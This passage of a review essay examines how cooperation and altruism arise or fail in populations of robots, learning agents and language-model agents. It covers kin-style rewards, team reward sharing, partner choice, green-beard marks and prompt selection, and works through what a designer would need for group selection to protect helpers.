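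In 50 trials for each of five settings, these robots mapped the area about as well as selfish ones and stayed farther apart. In settings with high or mixed values, they also reduced the risk weighted by value, and less valuable robots did more of the dangerous exploration. Butler and colleagues prove that the robots reach the best joint plan only under a strong mathematical condition. Without it, they may settle on a plan that no robot could improve alone but the team could improve together.

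Karam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems*, applied the rule to whole teams. A team may give up a robot if the receiving team's gain, weighted by importance, exceeds the giving team's loss. Earlier work had shown that such transfers lead to the best overall allocation when robots are identical and have diminishing returns. That guarantee fails when robots have different skills, and finding the best allocation soon becomes impractical, so they trained a neural network to imitate exact solutions. The network chose the right team for 90 per cent of robots, compared with 82 per cent when no robot is ever moved. Among the robots that should have moved, it chose the right team for only 67 per cent.

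In five physical trials with 15 robots fighting a simulated fire, teams reached the stopping threshold every time when the network transferred robots between them, and twice when the teams were fixed. This is some evidence that moving robots helps, but it doesn't show that Hamilton's rule is a better way to decide the moves than another rule.

All three controllers get their altruism from weights that a designer sets, and none copies robots according to their success. So their tests don't show whether sacrifice would survive selection. If robots could report their own importance, the others would also give way to one that overstated it.

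### Teams that share rewards

In a cruder version of kinship, agents share rewards fully within their team and not at all outside it. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, gave each agent the average reward of its team. These teams didn't compete in matches, unlike those in the previous section.

Thirty agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma with c at 1 and b at 2, 5 or 10. The program drew each counterpart's team at random with equal probability, so with five teams an agent met a team-mate a fifth of the time. Each agent saw its counterpart's team before acting. Agents in teams always earned more than agents on their own. When b was 5 or 10, every division into teams did about as well as a single team of thirty.

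Radke and colleagues calculate that an agent gains by cooperating if its chance of meeting a team-mate, ν, is at least 2c/(b + c). By that standard, agents had an incentive to defect in 7 of the 12 team arrangements with b at 5 or 10, yet they cooperated anyway. However, the formula assumes that an agent bears the full cost of helping an outsider, although its team shares that cost too. If the team shares every payoff equally, helping always takes c from the team's total and adds b with probability ν, so the condition is ν ≥ c/b. Under this condition, agents had an incentive to defect in only 4 of the 12 arrangements.

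Both formulas assume that an agent acts without knowing its counterpart's team, so they only partly explain these results. These agents did know, and helping an outsider could only lower their reward. With five teams of six, they defected against outsiders when b was 2 but learned to cooperate with them when b was 5. Noise in the reward may be one reason. Helping an outsider lowers an agent's reward by only a sixth of a point, while a single team-mate's result can shift it by a whole point when b is 5. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but if it's right, agents that learned more accurately would help outsiders less.

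The result in Cleanup was more surprising, because agents split into two or three teams collected more apples than agents on a single team. Six agents played as individuals, as one team, as two teams of three or as three teams of two, with eight trials of each. The individuals did badly, as expected. The single team usually had four agents cleaning and two picking apples, while the agents split into smaller teams usually had two cleaning and four picking.

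The single team must have failed to learn the better division of labour rather than lacked an incentive for it, since each member's reward was the average for the whole group. It probably failed because it is harder to tell who earned a shared reward in a larger team.

With two cleaners and four apple pickers, two teams of three could each supply one cleaner. With three teams of two, the same split left one team with two pickers and the others with one picker and one cleaner each. If all four pickers ate equally, the free-riding team averaged twice as much per member as the others. A program that copied agents by their team's reward would then favour the free riders. Selection between teams can't protect helping if most of the benefit goes to other teams, as it does when they all use the same river.

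### Learning to choose partners

In all these systems, the developer decides which agents have a stake in one another's rewards. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) instead describes agents that were rewarded only for their own scores but could choose whom to play. In each round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, every agent picked a partner after seeing only what each of the others did in its last game. The chosen agent couldn't refuse. Two cooperators earned 3 points each, and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector played a cooperator, the defector earned 4 and the cooperator got nothing.

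With random pairing, the agents learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, they went through four phases.

| Training episodes | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Up to about 2,500 | Chose partners poorly and learned to defect |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | Found partners that had just cooperated, and exploited them |
| 5,000 to 15,000 | Began to retaliate; mutual cooperation overtook exploitation at about 10,000 |
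| After 15,000 | Mostly cooperated with each other, with tit-for-tat the most common strategy |

The payoffs help to explain the order. In any game, an agent scores 1 point less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever its partner does. But an agent that has just cooperated attracts more partners, and each extra game of mutual cooperation is worth 3 points. Cooperating therefore raises an agent's total score if it brings in, on average, more than one such game for every three times the agent cooperates. In the second phase these extra games were worth little, because the agents that sought out cooperators defected against them. Once cooperators retaliated, an exploiter got 1 point instead of 4, so it could no longer score well just by finding a cooperator.

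Partners chose retaliating agents less often, though, because an agent that defected to punish an exploiter looked like a defector in the next round. In the third phase, agents that always cooperated earned the most, because they never looked like defectors while others did the punishing. Anastassacos and colleagues didn't copy agents by score. A program that did would favour these unconditional cooperators over the agents that protected them, and defectors might then return. A longer record could help, since it would let agents distinguish a punisher from an exploiter.

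The result also depended on how often agents tried random actions. With more exploration, agents moved through the phases faster but cooperated less at the end. With too little exploration, they hadn't reached cooperation even after twice as many episodes.

The matching program in Wang and colleagues' experiment ranked agents by helpfulness. No trainer ranked these agents that way, but the environment still showed every agent a true record of each agent's last move. Agents that can't see such records need some other sign of who helps.

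### Green beards and forged marks

Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark, lets them recognise it in others and makes them help whoever has it. Richard Dawkins later called this a green beard. As *Selfish genetic elements* explains, the thought experiment shows that relatedness at the gene for helping matters, not relatedness across the whole genome. Two strangers with the mark share that gene, even if they share few others.

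Ordinary kin recognition is less direct. *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (2011) describes it as having separate genes for the mark and the helping. A family resemblance then suggests that two animals probably share the gene for helping.

Both depend on the mark and the behaviour staying together. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* calls a gene "falsebeard" if it keeps the mark but drops the helping. If a share m of a large population has the mark, and a share x of those help while the rest are forgers, then in random pairs a helper earns m(xb − c) on average, a forger earns mxb and an unmarked agent earns nothing. Forgers always earn mc more than helpers. If b is 3 and c is 1, helpers do better than unmarked agents only while more than a third of the marked agents help, and forgers keep pushing that share down. The mutant in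 the 64-agent game was a forger, since it kept the genotype that brought it help.

Green beards exist in nature. When the soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* starves, its cells gather into a single body, and about 20 per cent of them die forming a stalk that helps the rest spread as spores. According to *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, some strains cheat by producing more than their share of spores. Gruenheit, Parkinson and colleagues (2017), in *A polychromatic ‘greenbeard’ locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba*, found that a genome region called Tgr acts as a green beard with many variants, or "colours". These variants affect how strongly two strains' proteins bind, which predicts how well the strains cooperate.

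### Marks that keep changing

When a mark succeeds, it becomes common, and defectors then gain by copying it. In several models, some cooperation persists because new marks can arise. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a model by Hales in which agents prefer to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with others that have the same mark. Cooperation flourished if there were enough possible marks. At any time there were a few mostly cooperative clusters, but their marks kept changing.

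This resembles the haystack model with one founder per group. A helper that mutates to an unused mark starts a new cluster. The cluster grows until a selfish agent appears inside it or arrives with the same mark, and then it decays. Cooperation survives if new clusters form fast enough to replace the old ones. The number of possible marks matters because a mutation must usually land on one that nobody is using. If ten marks are in use, a random change lands on one of them half the time when there are twenty possible marks, but only 1 per cent of the time when there are a thousand.

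The review also describes a well-known model by Riolo and others, in which an agent helps anyone whose mark is close enough to its own. Agents with close enough marks must help each other, so the model excludes forgers, which keep the mark but refuse to help.

A looser link between mark and behaviour can even be an advantage. *Phenotype affinity mediated interactions can facilitate the evolution of cooperation* (2018) discusses a model of "beard chromodynamics", in which agents live in a spatial structure and inherit beard colour and behaviour through loosely linked genes. Loosening the link made the population fluctuate less, preserved more beard colours and raised cooperation. Spatial structure may be important. *Evolutionary game dynamics in phenotype space* (2008) reports that cooperation through marks had generally been hard to produce in earlier models where everyone could meet everyone,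 although its own model does so without spatial structure.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) points out that cooperation based on marks isn't an equilibrium, because an agent can always gain by keeping its mark and defecting. Such cooperation lasts only as long as the mix of marks and behaviours keeps changing. In these models, forgers arise by random mutation. But an agent that learns and can choose its own mark could copy whichever one attracts the most help, so a large supply of possible marks would offer little protection.

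The same paper studies agents that respond to how similar their policies are, rather than to a mark unrelated to policy. If the comparison is accurate and covers how an agent treats others, a selfish agent can't pass as a helper without changing what it does.

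## Populations of language-model agents

A language-model agent takes much of its behaviour from its prompt, the written instructions it receives before it acts. Selection can therefore act on this text instead of on genes or network weights. A successful agent can spread without retraining when a program copies its prompt or when users adopt instructions that worked for somebody else.

### Users who imitate higher earners

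*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each run an assistant. Each user picks one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. The researchers had asked each model to write 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games, 9,216 in all, first in plain language and then as code. They used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic", so that the results wouldn't depend on one word.

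The games last 20 rounds. In each round a player cooperates or defects, and then learns how many others cooperated but not which ones.

- In the public goods game, a contribution costs 1 point and creates 2, which the whole group shares equally.
- In the collective-risk game, a player who doesn't contribute keeps 1 point, and everyone gets 2 points if at least half the group contributes.
- In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows. Intensive harvesting takes twice as much as restrained harvesting, and one round of it by everyone destroys a full stock for good.

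In each generation, users play four games in random groups. Each user then compares scores with one random other user and adopts that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

The gap is the other user's score minus the user's own, with scores scaled from 0 (the lowest a player could get) to 1 (the highest). When β is 1, a user copies 50 per cent of the time if the scores are equal and 73 per cent of the time if the gap is as large as possible. Mutation changes each of a user's two choices with a probability of 0.25 per cent. Willis and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each game and group size, and averaged the results over the last 100 generations. Welfare is the total score, scaled from 0 per cent for the worst possible total to 100 per cent for the best.

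| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why Collective users persist in small groups in the public goods and common resource games. A random group of four is more likely than one of 64 to consist entirely of Collective users, and such groups might score well enough to make up for what Collective users lose in other groups.

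### Does group selection explain the small groups?

Willis and colleagues don't test this suggestion. The calculations below are not theirs, but they use the paper's settings and results.

In the public goods game, contributing costs the agent c = 1 and produces a benefit b = 2, which the group shares equally. In a group of four, the contributor's own share, b/n, is 0.5, which is less than the cost, so random grouping can't favour unconditional helping. If Collective simply meant "always contribute", group selection would be too weak to help.

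Without selection, the Collective share would average 50 per cent, because mutation is equally likely to turn a Collective user Selfish or a Selfish user Collective. The 40 per cent share is below this baseline, so selection worked against Collective users in groups of four too, though less strongly than in groups of 64. Only the common resource game is above the baseline, at 56 per cent with a standard error of 2 points.

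The contributor's own return seems to explain little of why selection was weaker in small groups. That return falls from 0.5 in a group of four to about 0.03 in a group of 64, but imitation depends on the gap in scores as a share of the possible range, and on that scale the net loss from contributing only rises from a quarter to a third. If Collective users always contributed and Selfish users never did, imitation and mutation would balance at about 2 per cent Collective in groups of four and 1.5 per cent in groups of 64, whereas the simulated shares were 40 and 11 per cent.

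So the two kinds of user can't have behaved very differently, and the welfare figures support this. In the public goods game, welfare equals the share of moves that are contributions. In groups of four, 65 per cent of moves were contributions although only 40 per cent of users were Collective, so the Selfish strategies must have contributed on at least two fifths of their moves. In groups of 64, 11 per cent of users were Collective but only 4 per cent of moves were contributions, so even the Collective strategies must have contributed on fewer than half of their moves.

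### Strategies that respond to the group

The code that Willis and colleagues print shows the same thing. A typical Collective strategy from GPT contributes in the first round, continues while at least half the group contributes, and otherwise stops until the others' contributions recover. A typical Selfish strategy from Gemini defects at first but may begin to contribute once half the group does, and then continues as long as it earns at least a point a round.

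A simple rule of this kind is enough to change the outcome. The agent contributes in the first round and afterwards only if all its companions contributed in the round before. According to Willis and colleagues, this is the reference rule closest to Gemini's Collective strategies in the public goods game. In a population of these conditional agents and free riders who never contribute, a conditional agent grouped with any free rider in a group of four loses half a point in the first round and then stops contributing. With three companions that follow the same rule, it earns 40 points over the game, while a free rider in its place would earn 21.5. Conditional agents earn more on average than free riders once they make up about 30 per cent of the population. In groups of 64, they must make up about 95 per cent, because a single free rider ends cooperation for the whole group.

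This seems to explain the public goods result better than group selection alone. Like tit-for-tat, these strategies receive more help than free riders do, even though matching is random. Group selection still plays some part, since groups that happen to contain only conditional helpers outscore the others, but this chance grouping wouldn't protect unconditional helpers.

The paper's robustness checks point the same way. The table shows the Collective share in groups of four.

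| Setting | Public goods | Collective risk | Common resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs (4 games per generation, β = 1) | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| 16 games per generation | 40% | 19% | 54% |
| Weaker imitation (β = 0.25) | 53% | 26% | 61% |
| Stronger imitation (β = 4) | 18% | 24% | 12% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that playing more games averages out the luck of being in a good group, which is what multilevel selection acts on. Going from 4 games to 16 changed almost nothing, but this is only moderate evidence against their suggestion. When imitation is this weak, copying depends almost entirely on average scores, which the number of games doesn't change.

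The effect of imitation strength is stronger evidence. In the public goods and common resource games, the Collective attitude's share fell steeply as imitation, and so selection, grew stronger. It should have risen if selection favoured that attitude. The 53 per cent under weak imitation fits conditional strategies, which do well only while they are common.

In the common resource game, much of the Collective attitude's apparent success was due to the success of Gemini. In groups of four, Gemini users made up 84 per cent of the population, split almost evenly between Collective (43 per cent) and Selfish (41 per cent). Under strong imitation, 87 per cent of users ran Gemini with a Selfish prompt, and welfare was 94 per cent, so these Selfish strategies evidently preserved the stock. One possible reason is that a player that always harvests intensively depletes its own future harvest. Alongside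 three restrained players, it earns only about 15 per cent more over the 20 rounds than one that holds back. In a group of 64, it earns nearly twice as much as one that holds back.

The collective-risk game lies in between. In a group of four, a contribution decides the outcome only if exactly one of the three companions contributes. If companions act independently, this happens at most 44 per cent of the time, so a contribution of 1 point returns at most 0.89 points on average. In a group of 64 it returns at most about 0.2. The Collective share was nevertheless low at both sizes. Willis and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because the Collective strategies contribute more than the group needs, so a Selfish user can keep a point without endangering the benefit.

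### Comparing agents with their own table

A second study, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), shows how much depends on whom an agent is compared with. Language models played a different collective-risk game, choosing each move directly. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, everyone loses all remaining savings with probability p. A fair share is 20 units per player.

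Four of the five models contributed about the fair share whenever there was any risk, however small. The models differed in the last round. When the pool was short of the target by one round of fair shares, Qwen3-235B contributed nothing in 92 per cent of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 0.1 per cent. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

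If p = 0.9 and five players pay 20 while the sixth skips its last payment of 2, the pool misses the target. The five can then expect to keep 2 units each, and the defaulter 2.2. The defaulter does better than the rest of its group, but it would have kept 20 by paying in full.

Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that imitate higher earners, using the payoffs they had measured at mixed tables. When the whole population was a single table of six, selection favoured Qwen. At p = 0.9, the models that selection favoured would reach the target in 47 per cent of games, against 76 per cent for a model picked at random. With 30 agents mixed at random over many tables, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The switch from Qwen to Gemini required a population of only seven or eight agents. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen in both cases.

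With one table, all selection is within the group, as it is when a training program ranks agents only within their own episode. The larger population doesn't show selection for altruism, though, because if the other five players pay their share, the sixth gets back more than it pays. Selection there favors players that don't ruin their own table. Huynh and colleagues also report that the winners changed under weak selection or when they removed one of the candidate models.

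### Teams with instructed goals

Neither simulation had lasting teams. Tonini and Galke (2025), however, used teams in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* to see whether repeated play and rivalry between groups reinforce each other in language models, as Efferson and colleagues proposed for humans. Six agents, all running the same small model, played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in one of three tournaments. In the first, there were no teams and every agent played every other agent. In the second, agents were split into two teams of three and played only members of the other team. In the third, they played both teammates and opponents. Tonini and Galke ran each tournament five times with each model.

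| Model | Repeated play only | Team rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The figures are the shares of moves on which agents cooperated. Two of the three models cooperated most in the combined tournament, mainly with their own team-mates. Tonini and Galke conclude that the combination fosters cooperation in models that understand the game. They think Cogito was the exception because it understood the game less well, since it scored worse on questions about the rules and the state of play.

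A simpler explanation is that the prompt's stated goal changed along with the tournament. Agents in the first tournament were told to get the highest personal score, those in the second the highest group score, and those in the third both. Under the payoffs in the prompt, two team-mates earn their team 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. An agent told to raise its team's score should therefore cooperate with team-mates just by following the instruction.

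The tournaments also differed in who played whom. Two fifths of the matches in the combined tournament were between team-mates, while the rivalry tournament had no such matches. Overall cooperation could therefore be higher in the combined tournament even if agents treated outsiders the same way in both.

This also matters for the most striking result, from the first round of matches, when agents didn't know who they were playing. Qwen3 cooperated on 39 per cent of these first moves in the combined tournament, against 26 or 27 per cent in the others. Phi4 cooperated on 43 per cent, against 29 per cent in both of the others. Tonini and Galke read this as greater willingness to cooperate with strangers. But a stranger in the combined tournament had a two-in-five chance of being a team-mate, while strangers in the rivalry tournament were always opponents.

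No agent in these tournaments was copied, so there was no selection. The experiment in effect used words to give agents a reward that counts their team-mates' gains. The team labels might also have had some influence, since *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) notes that language-model agents favour their own side in arbitrarily labelled groups. Separating these causes would require changing the goal sentence and the tournament one at a time.

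### Selection without groups

Several other studies do select agents, but only as individuals. They show how much cooperation can persist without group selection, and how easily other effects can be mistaken for selection.

In Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), twelve agents played a game in which they could donate to one another and take reputation into account. The six with the most resources survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after seeing the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o. All three models are now old. More importantly, the new agents wrote their own strategies instead of copying a survivor's, and a model may tend to write more generous strategies, or less generous ones, regardless of which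 agents survived.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, point out that Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out this kind of bias, and they measured it in their own experiment. Twenty agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds, and differed only in their prompts. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt. The same model wrote each new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no information about the payment rules. One market fined wrong answers, and another charged for output length. In a neutral control, the program removed two agents at random each round and also chose at random which agents' prompts to rewrite.

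| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charges for length | 37% | 10% |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% |

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the control, which had no selection, apparently because the model tends to add advice about careful work when it rewrites a prompt. Without the control, the whole rise from 37 to 94 per cent would have seemed to come from selection. With ten runs, the rise in the control wasn't statistically significant, so its true size is uncertain. The difference between 94 per cent with selection and 67 per cent without it was significant, and it is the better measure of what selection added.

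The agents in this market never interact, so it has no helpers or free riders, but its method of running a control without selection carries over to populations that do. Willis and colleagues can calculate their neutral baseline mathematically because their mutation rule is symmetric. When a language model rewrites the prompts, researchers can find the baseline only by running the population without selection. Selection can also remove variation quickly. In 8 of the 10 market runs with charges for length, every agent in the final population descended from one founder, which never happened in the control. Selection between groups can have little effect in a population that uniform.

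Baselines matter just as much when populations start uneven. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked models to write strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and let the strategies compete in a simulated population. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the same protocol to four newer models from three providers. His populations had 12 agents, each Aggressive, Cooperative or Neutral. Agents reproduced one at a time according to their payoffs until only one attitude was left. He ran each condition 500 times.

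If attitude made no difference to payoffs, each attitude would take over with a probability equal to its starting share, which is one third when all three start even. The Cooperative attitude took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompting style, and the Neutral attitude did in the other two. But Cooperative and Neutral strategies mostly cooperate with each other, so selection often favours neither over the other. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the basic prompt, for example, the Aggressive attitude took over in 2 per cent of runs and the other two in 49 per cent each.

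When 8 of the 12 agents started out Aggressive, chance alone would have made the population end up Aggressive in 67 per cent of runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Zúñiga Bolívar singles out for its aggressive outcomes, reached 77 per cent under one prompt when a tenth of all moves flipped at random, so selection favoured aggression modestly. Without the flipped moves, the figure was 65 per cent, close to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the basic prompt ended up Aggressive in only 12 per cent of runs from the same start, which means selection acted strongly against aggression. None of these populations had groups. Matches ran for 1,000 rounds, which gives agents that respond to their partner's moves ample time to protect themselves.

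*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* placed 50 GPT-4o agents on networks, without competing groups, and let their prompts replicate and mutate for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted, but its stability depended heavily on the shape of the network. Assortment may have contributed if copied prompts ended up near their parents.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated a small society of hunter-gatherers in which agents hunt, share food, fight and reproduce. Each run started with two agents of each of four moral types, and children inherited their parent's type exactly, which ruled out rewriting bias. Over 20 runs in four settings, the type that helped everyone survived to the end in 12 runs, the reciprocating type in 10, the type that helped only kin in 8, and the selfish type in 4.

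Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival. However, the selfish type was also defined as reproducing without caring for its young, in a world where newborns start with very little health and usually need food from a parent. Some of its failure may therefore come from neglecting offspring rather than from selfishness towards other adults. The kin-focused type, which fed its young and treated everyone else as a means to an end, did best of all when food was plentiful, surviving in 6 of 8 runs.

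### A clean test of group selection

At least one experiment has directly compared individual and group selection. According to Huynh and colleagues, Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues found in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026) that prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection, which is the direction the theory predicts. How much of such a difference is due to selection between groups depends on what else differs between the two conditions.

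A clean test would give every agent the same goal sentence and change only the rule for copying. One population would copy prompts by individual score, a second by the group's average score, and a third at random. The third would measure the drift caused by rewriting alone. Researchers would track contributions as well as prompts, since a "Selfish" prompt can produce a lot of helping. They could then analyze the change in helping with the Price equation, including its term for inexact copying.

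If agents either always help or never do, the theory predicts about 2 per cent helpers in Willis and colleagues' public goods game, with groups of four, their rules for imitation and mutation, and copying based on individual scores. Scoring each agent by its group's average on the same scale should raise this to about 96 per cent, even though the groups are still random. With conditional strategies the two figures should be closer together, and the gap would measure how much protection group selection adds to what the strategies already provide. An invasion test could then introduce a few agents instructed never to contribute, whose prompts are exempt from rewriting.

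## What a designer must secure, and what it costs

Suppose a developer trains fifty agents that play in groups of five, the numbers Wang and colleagues used. Each agent has 1 point, which it can keep or give up to help. Each point given up creates 2 points, which the whole group shares equally. In a group of five helpers, each agent earns 2 points, while in a group of five selfish agents, each earns 1. But a helper gets back only 0.4 of the point it gives up. The developer has to decide what the program copies, how alike group-mates should be, how to measure a group's output, how often to re-form the groups, and how to let newcomers in.

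### What to copy and what to score

If the program copies agents by their own points, helpers gain ground only when relatedness (r) is above 0.375, so matchmaking alone must raise r past that level. If it scores every agent by its group's average, helping raises an agent's score even in random groups. But one helper raises that average by only 0.2 points, a difference that chance can easily hide. Copying whole teams preserves combinations that work, but it also preserves any free rider in a good team.

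The program can also copy a reward module that all five players share, as Wang and colleagues did. That protects a generous module even in random groups, but not the policies if the program still copies them according to each player's own points.

Whether the program uses the total or the average makes no difference when groups are the same size, but if sizes vary, the total favours large groups even when their members do badly.

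### How much cloning or matching is enough

The table shows r when every group has the same mix of copies and the different lines are otherwise unrelated.

| Members of each group | r in a very large pool | r in a pool of fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of one agent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four copies and one other | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Three copies of one, two of another | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Three copies and two others | 0.30 | 0.27 |
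| Two pairs of copies and one other | 0.20 | 0.17 |

In a small pool, two agents picked at random are sometimes copies of each other, so group-mates differ less from random pairs. This pushes the three-and-two arrangement just below 0.375. Four copies leave a reasonable margin.

Matching can replace cloning if the program can identify helpers. If half of a large pool are helpers and the program misclassifies each agent with probability e, then grouping agents with the same classification gives r = (1 − 2e)². This is 0.64 with 10 per cent errors and 0.36 with 20 per cent. The program can therefore misclassify just under a fifth of the agents and still protect the helpers.

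The judge must be more accurate when helpers are rare. If only a tenth of the pool helps, a 10 per cent error rate means that half the agents judged to be helpers are selfish, and r falls from 0.64 to 0.39. If a twentieth of the pool helps, r is 0.25, so matching that would maintain helping once it was common can fail to establish it. These figures assume that errors are random, but selfish agents that can fake the sign of a helper will cause errors in their own favour.

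### Newcomers and lasting groups

Newcomers drawn at random from a large pool lower r by an amount that depends on how the program rebuilds the groups. In one design, the program refills each group every round with five copies of a single parent. In the other, groups persist between rounds, and the program fills the next round's places with copies of randomly chosen members. In both designs, a newcomer takes each place instead with the probability shown.

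| Chance that a newcomer takes a place | r with one parent per group | r in lasting groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.10 |

At 20 per cent, one newcomer joins each group per round on average. Groups rebuilt from one parent can absorb that, but lasting groups can't, because earlier newcomers have left descendants there.

When groups last, helpers also compete with the companions they have just helped, so the program has to let successful groups replace unsuccessful ones. With ten groups of five, newcomers can fill roughly 12 per cent of places under the condition that Lehmann and colleagues derived for groups that divide, assuming weak selection.

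A safer way to admit a newcomer is to make five copies of it and put them in a group of their own. A selfish newcomer then has no helpers to exploit, and its group averages 1 point per agent while groups of helpers average 2.

Copies that keep learning can also come to behave differently from one another. One that has learned to stop helping affects its group in the same way as a selfish newcomer, so the developer has to rebuild the groups before many copies have changed, or give the copies a shared reward that learning can't alter. Rebuilding very often has a drawback too. In Wang and colleagues' system, players changed every episode, and the weights the reward network gave to particular players ended up positive but otherwise arbitrary. They attribute this to random matching, which put little pressure on the network to specialise.

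### How many episodes group selection needs

Suppose luck gives an agent's score a standard deviation of 2.5 points per episode. The developer wants to compare two candidates, one of which adds a net point to its group's total, either by helping or by picking faster. The test is long enough when the difference between their average scores is twice its standard error. This takes 8v/d² episodes per candidate, where v is the variance of a single score and d is the true difference.

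| What the program scores | Difference between candidates | Episodes if each agent has its own luck | Episodes if the group shares its luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's own points | 1 point | 50 | 50 |
| Average of five unrelated agents | 0.2 points | 250 | 1,250 |
| Average of five copies | 1 point | 10 | 50 |

The top row applies only to faster picking, because helping lowers an agent's own score. To get the same signal, a mixed group needs five times as many episodes if its members' luck is independent, because averaging shrinks the candidate's effect more than it shrinks the noise. If the whole group shares the same luck, for example when a poor map leaves everyone short of fruit, averaging doesn't reduce the noise, and the group needs 25 times as many episodes.

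Scoring groups of copies takes no fewer episodes than scoring individuals, because each episode tests one candidate instead of five. Testing fifty candidates takes 500 episodes with either method and 2,500 with mixed groups. If group members share the same luck, scoring individuals still takes 500 episodes, but copies take 2,500 and mixed groups take 12,500.

Wang and colleagues could run thousands of episodes per agent. Giving each new episode a weight of one thousandth in a running average leaves about as much noise as a plain average of 2,000 episodes. Their waiting period of four million steps amounts to 4,000 episodes, and with 500 episodes running at once, each of the fifty agents could play in about fifty of them at a time. But such a long average responds slowly when an agent stops helping, because half its weight is on results more than about 700 episodes old. Thousands of episodes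 per candidate may also be too expensive for physical robots, or for language-model agents that cost money at every step.

### Few groups and little variety

Running more episodes measures the groups more accurately, but there are still only ten of them. If the program copies the best two groups of clones over the other eight, all fifty agents descend from two parents after a single round. Even without selection, if each new group copied a randomly chosen old one, chance would remove half the variation between groups in about seven rounds. Fifty agents copied separately would take about 34 rounds to lose as much. A useful type that starts in one group can therefore disappear by chance before selection can spread it.

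Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that agents built on similar models share biases, security weaknesses and ways of failing, and suggest using varied models and monitoring for correlated behaviour. The problem is extreme in a population of clones, because an input that breaks one agent can break them all.

Copying a shared reward module loses less variety than copying whole clones, because the five policies can still differ. It also avoids the limit of ten groups, since the program can draw a different module for every episode and compare as many as time allows. For this system, a shared module with separate policies seems a better starting point than whole clones, as long as the developer checks that selection on individual points isn't making the policies selfish.

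### Closed training and open deployment

The developer controls all of these choices in a closed training run, but nobody does once many owners deploy agents. Users choose assistants that serve them well, and companies drop products that earn less. Hammond and colleagues treat such choices as selection pressures, alongside training. They doubt that changing agents' objectives or learning methods will help where independent, self-interested developers can decline to make those changes.

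In a simulation by Willis and colleagues, users can tell each other which model and attitude they chose and how well they did, but not what strategy the assistant follows, because users usually can't see that. Someone who copies a successful set-up may therefore not know that it succeeded at other people's expense. In large groups, selfish set-ups took over. Real users may switch more slowly, since the simulation has no brand loyalty or switching costs.

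Willis and colleagues give the example of an online service that many assistants share. Each assistant does better by sending more requests, but if too many do so, the service slows down for everyone. The owner can't require users to run clones or accept a common reward, but it can limit how many requests each account makes. The limit reduces how much an agent gains by acting selfishly, and it works whatever the agents' motives. More generally, Willis and colleagues recommend reputation systems, channels for communication, and limits on what agents can do.

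### When protected helpers meet strangers

Suppose training succeeds and all fifty agents help unconditionally. The developer then releases them into random groups with one selfish agent among them and continues to copy agents based on their individual points. The selfish agent earns 2.6 points and the helpers average just under 2. If copying is in proportion to points, selfish agents growing at the expected rate become a majority after about 14 rounds.

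Protection can hide this weakness. In a group of copies, agents never meet a free rider, so one that would go on helping a free rider scores the same as one that would stop. Selection therefore can't favour the one that would stop.

Some evidence suggests that this matters, but little of it tests the exact change from protected to random groups, and Wang and colleagues didn't test it. When André and Nolfi paired unconditional robot helpers with unrelated partners, helping quickly declined.

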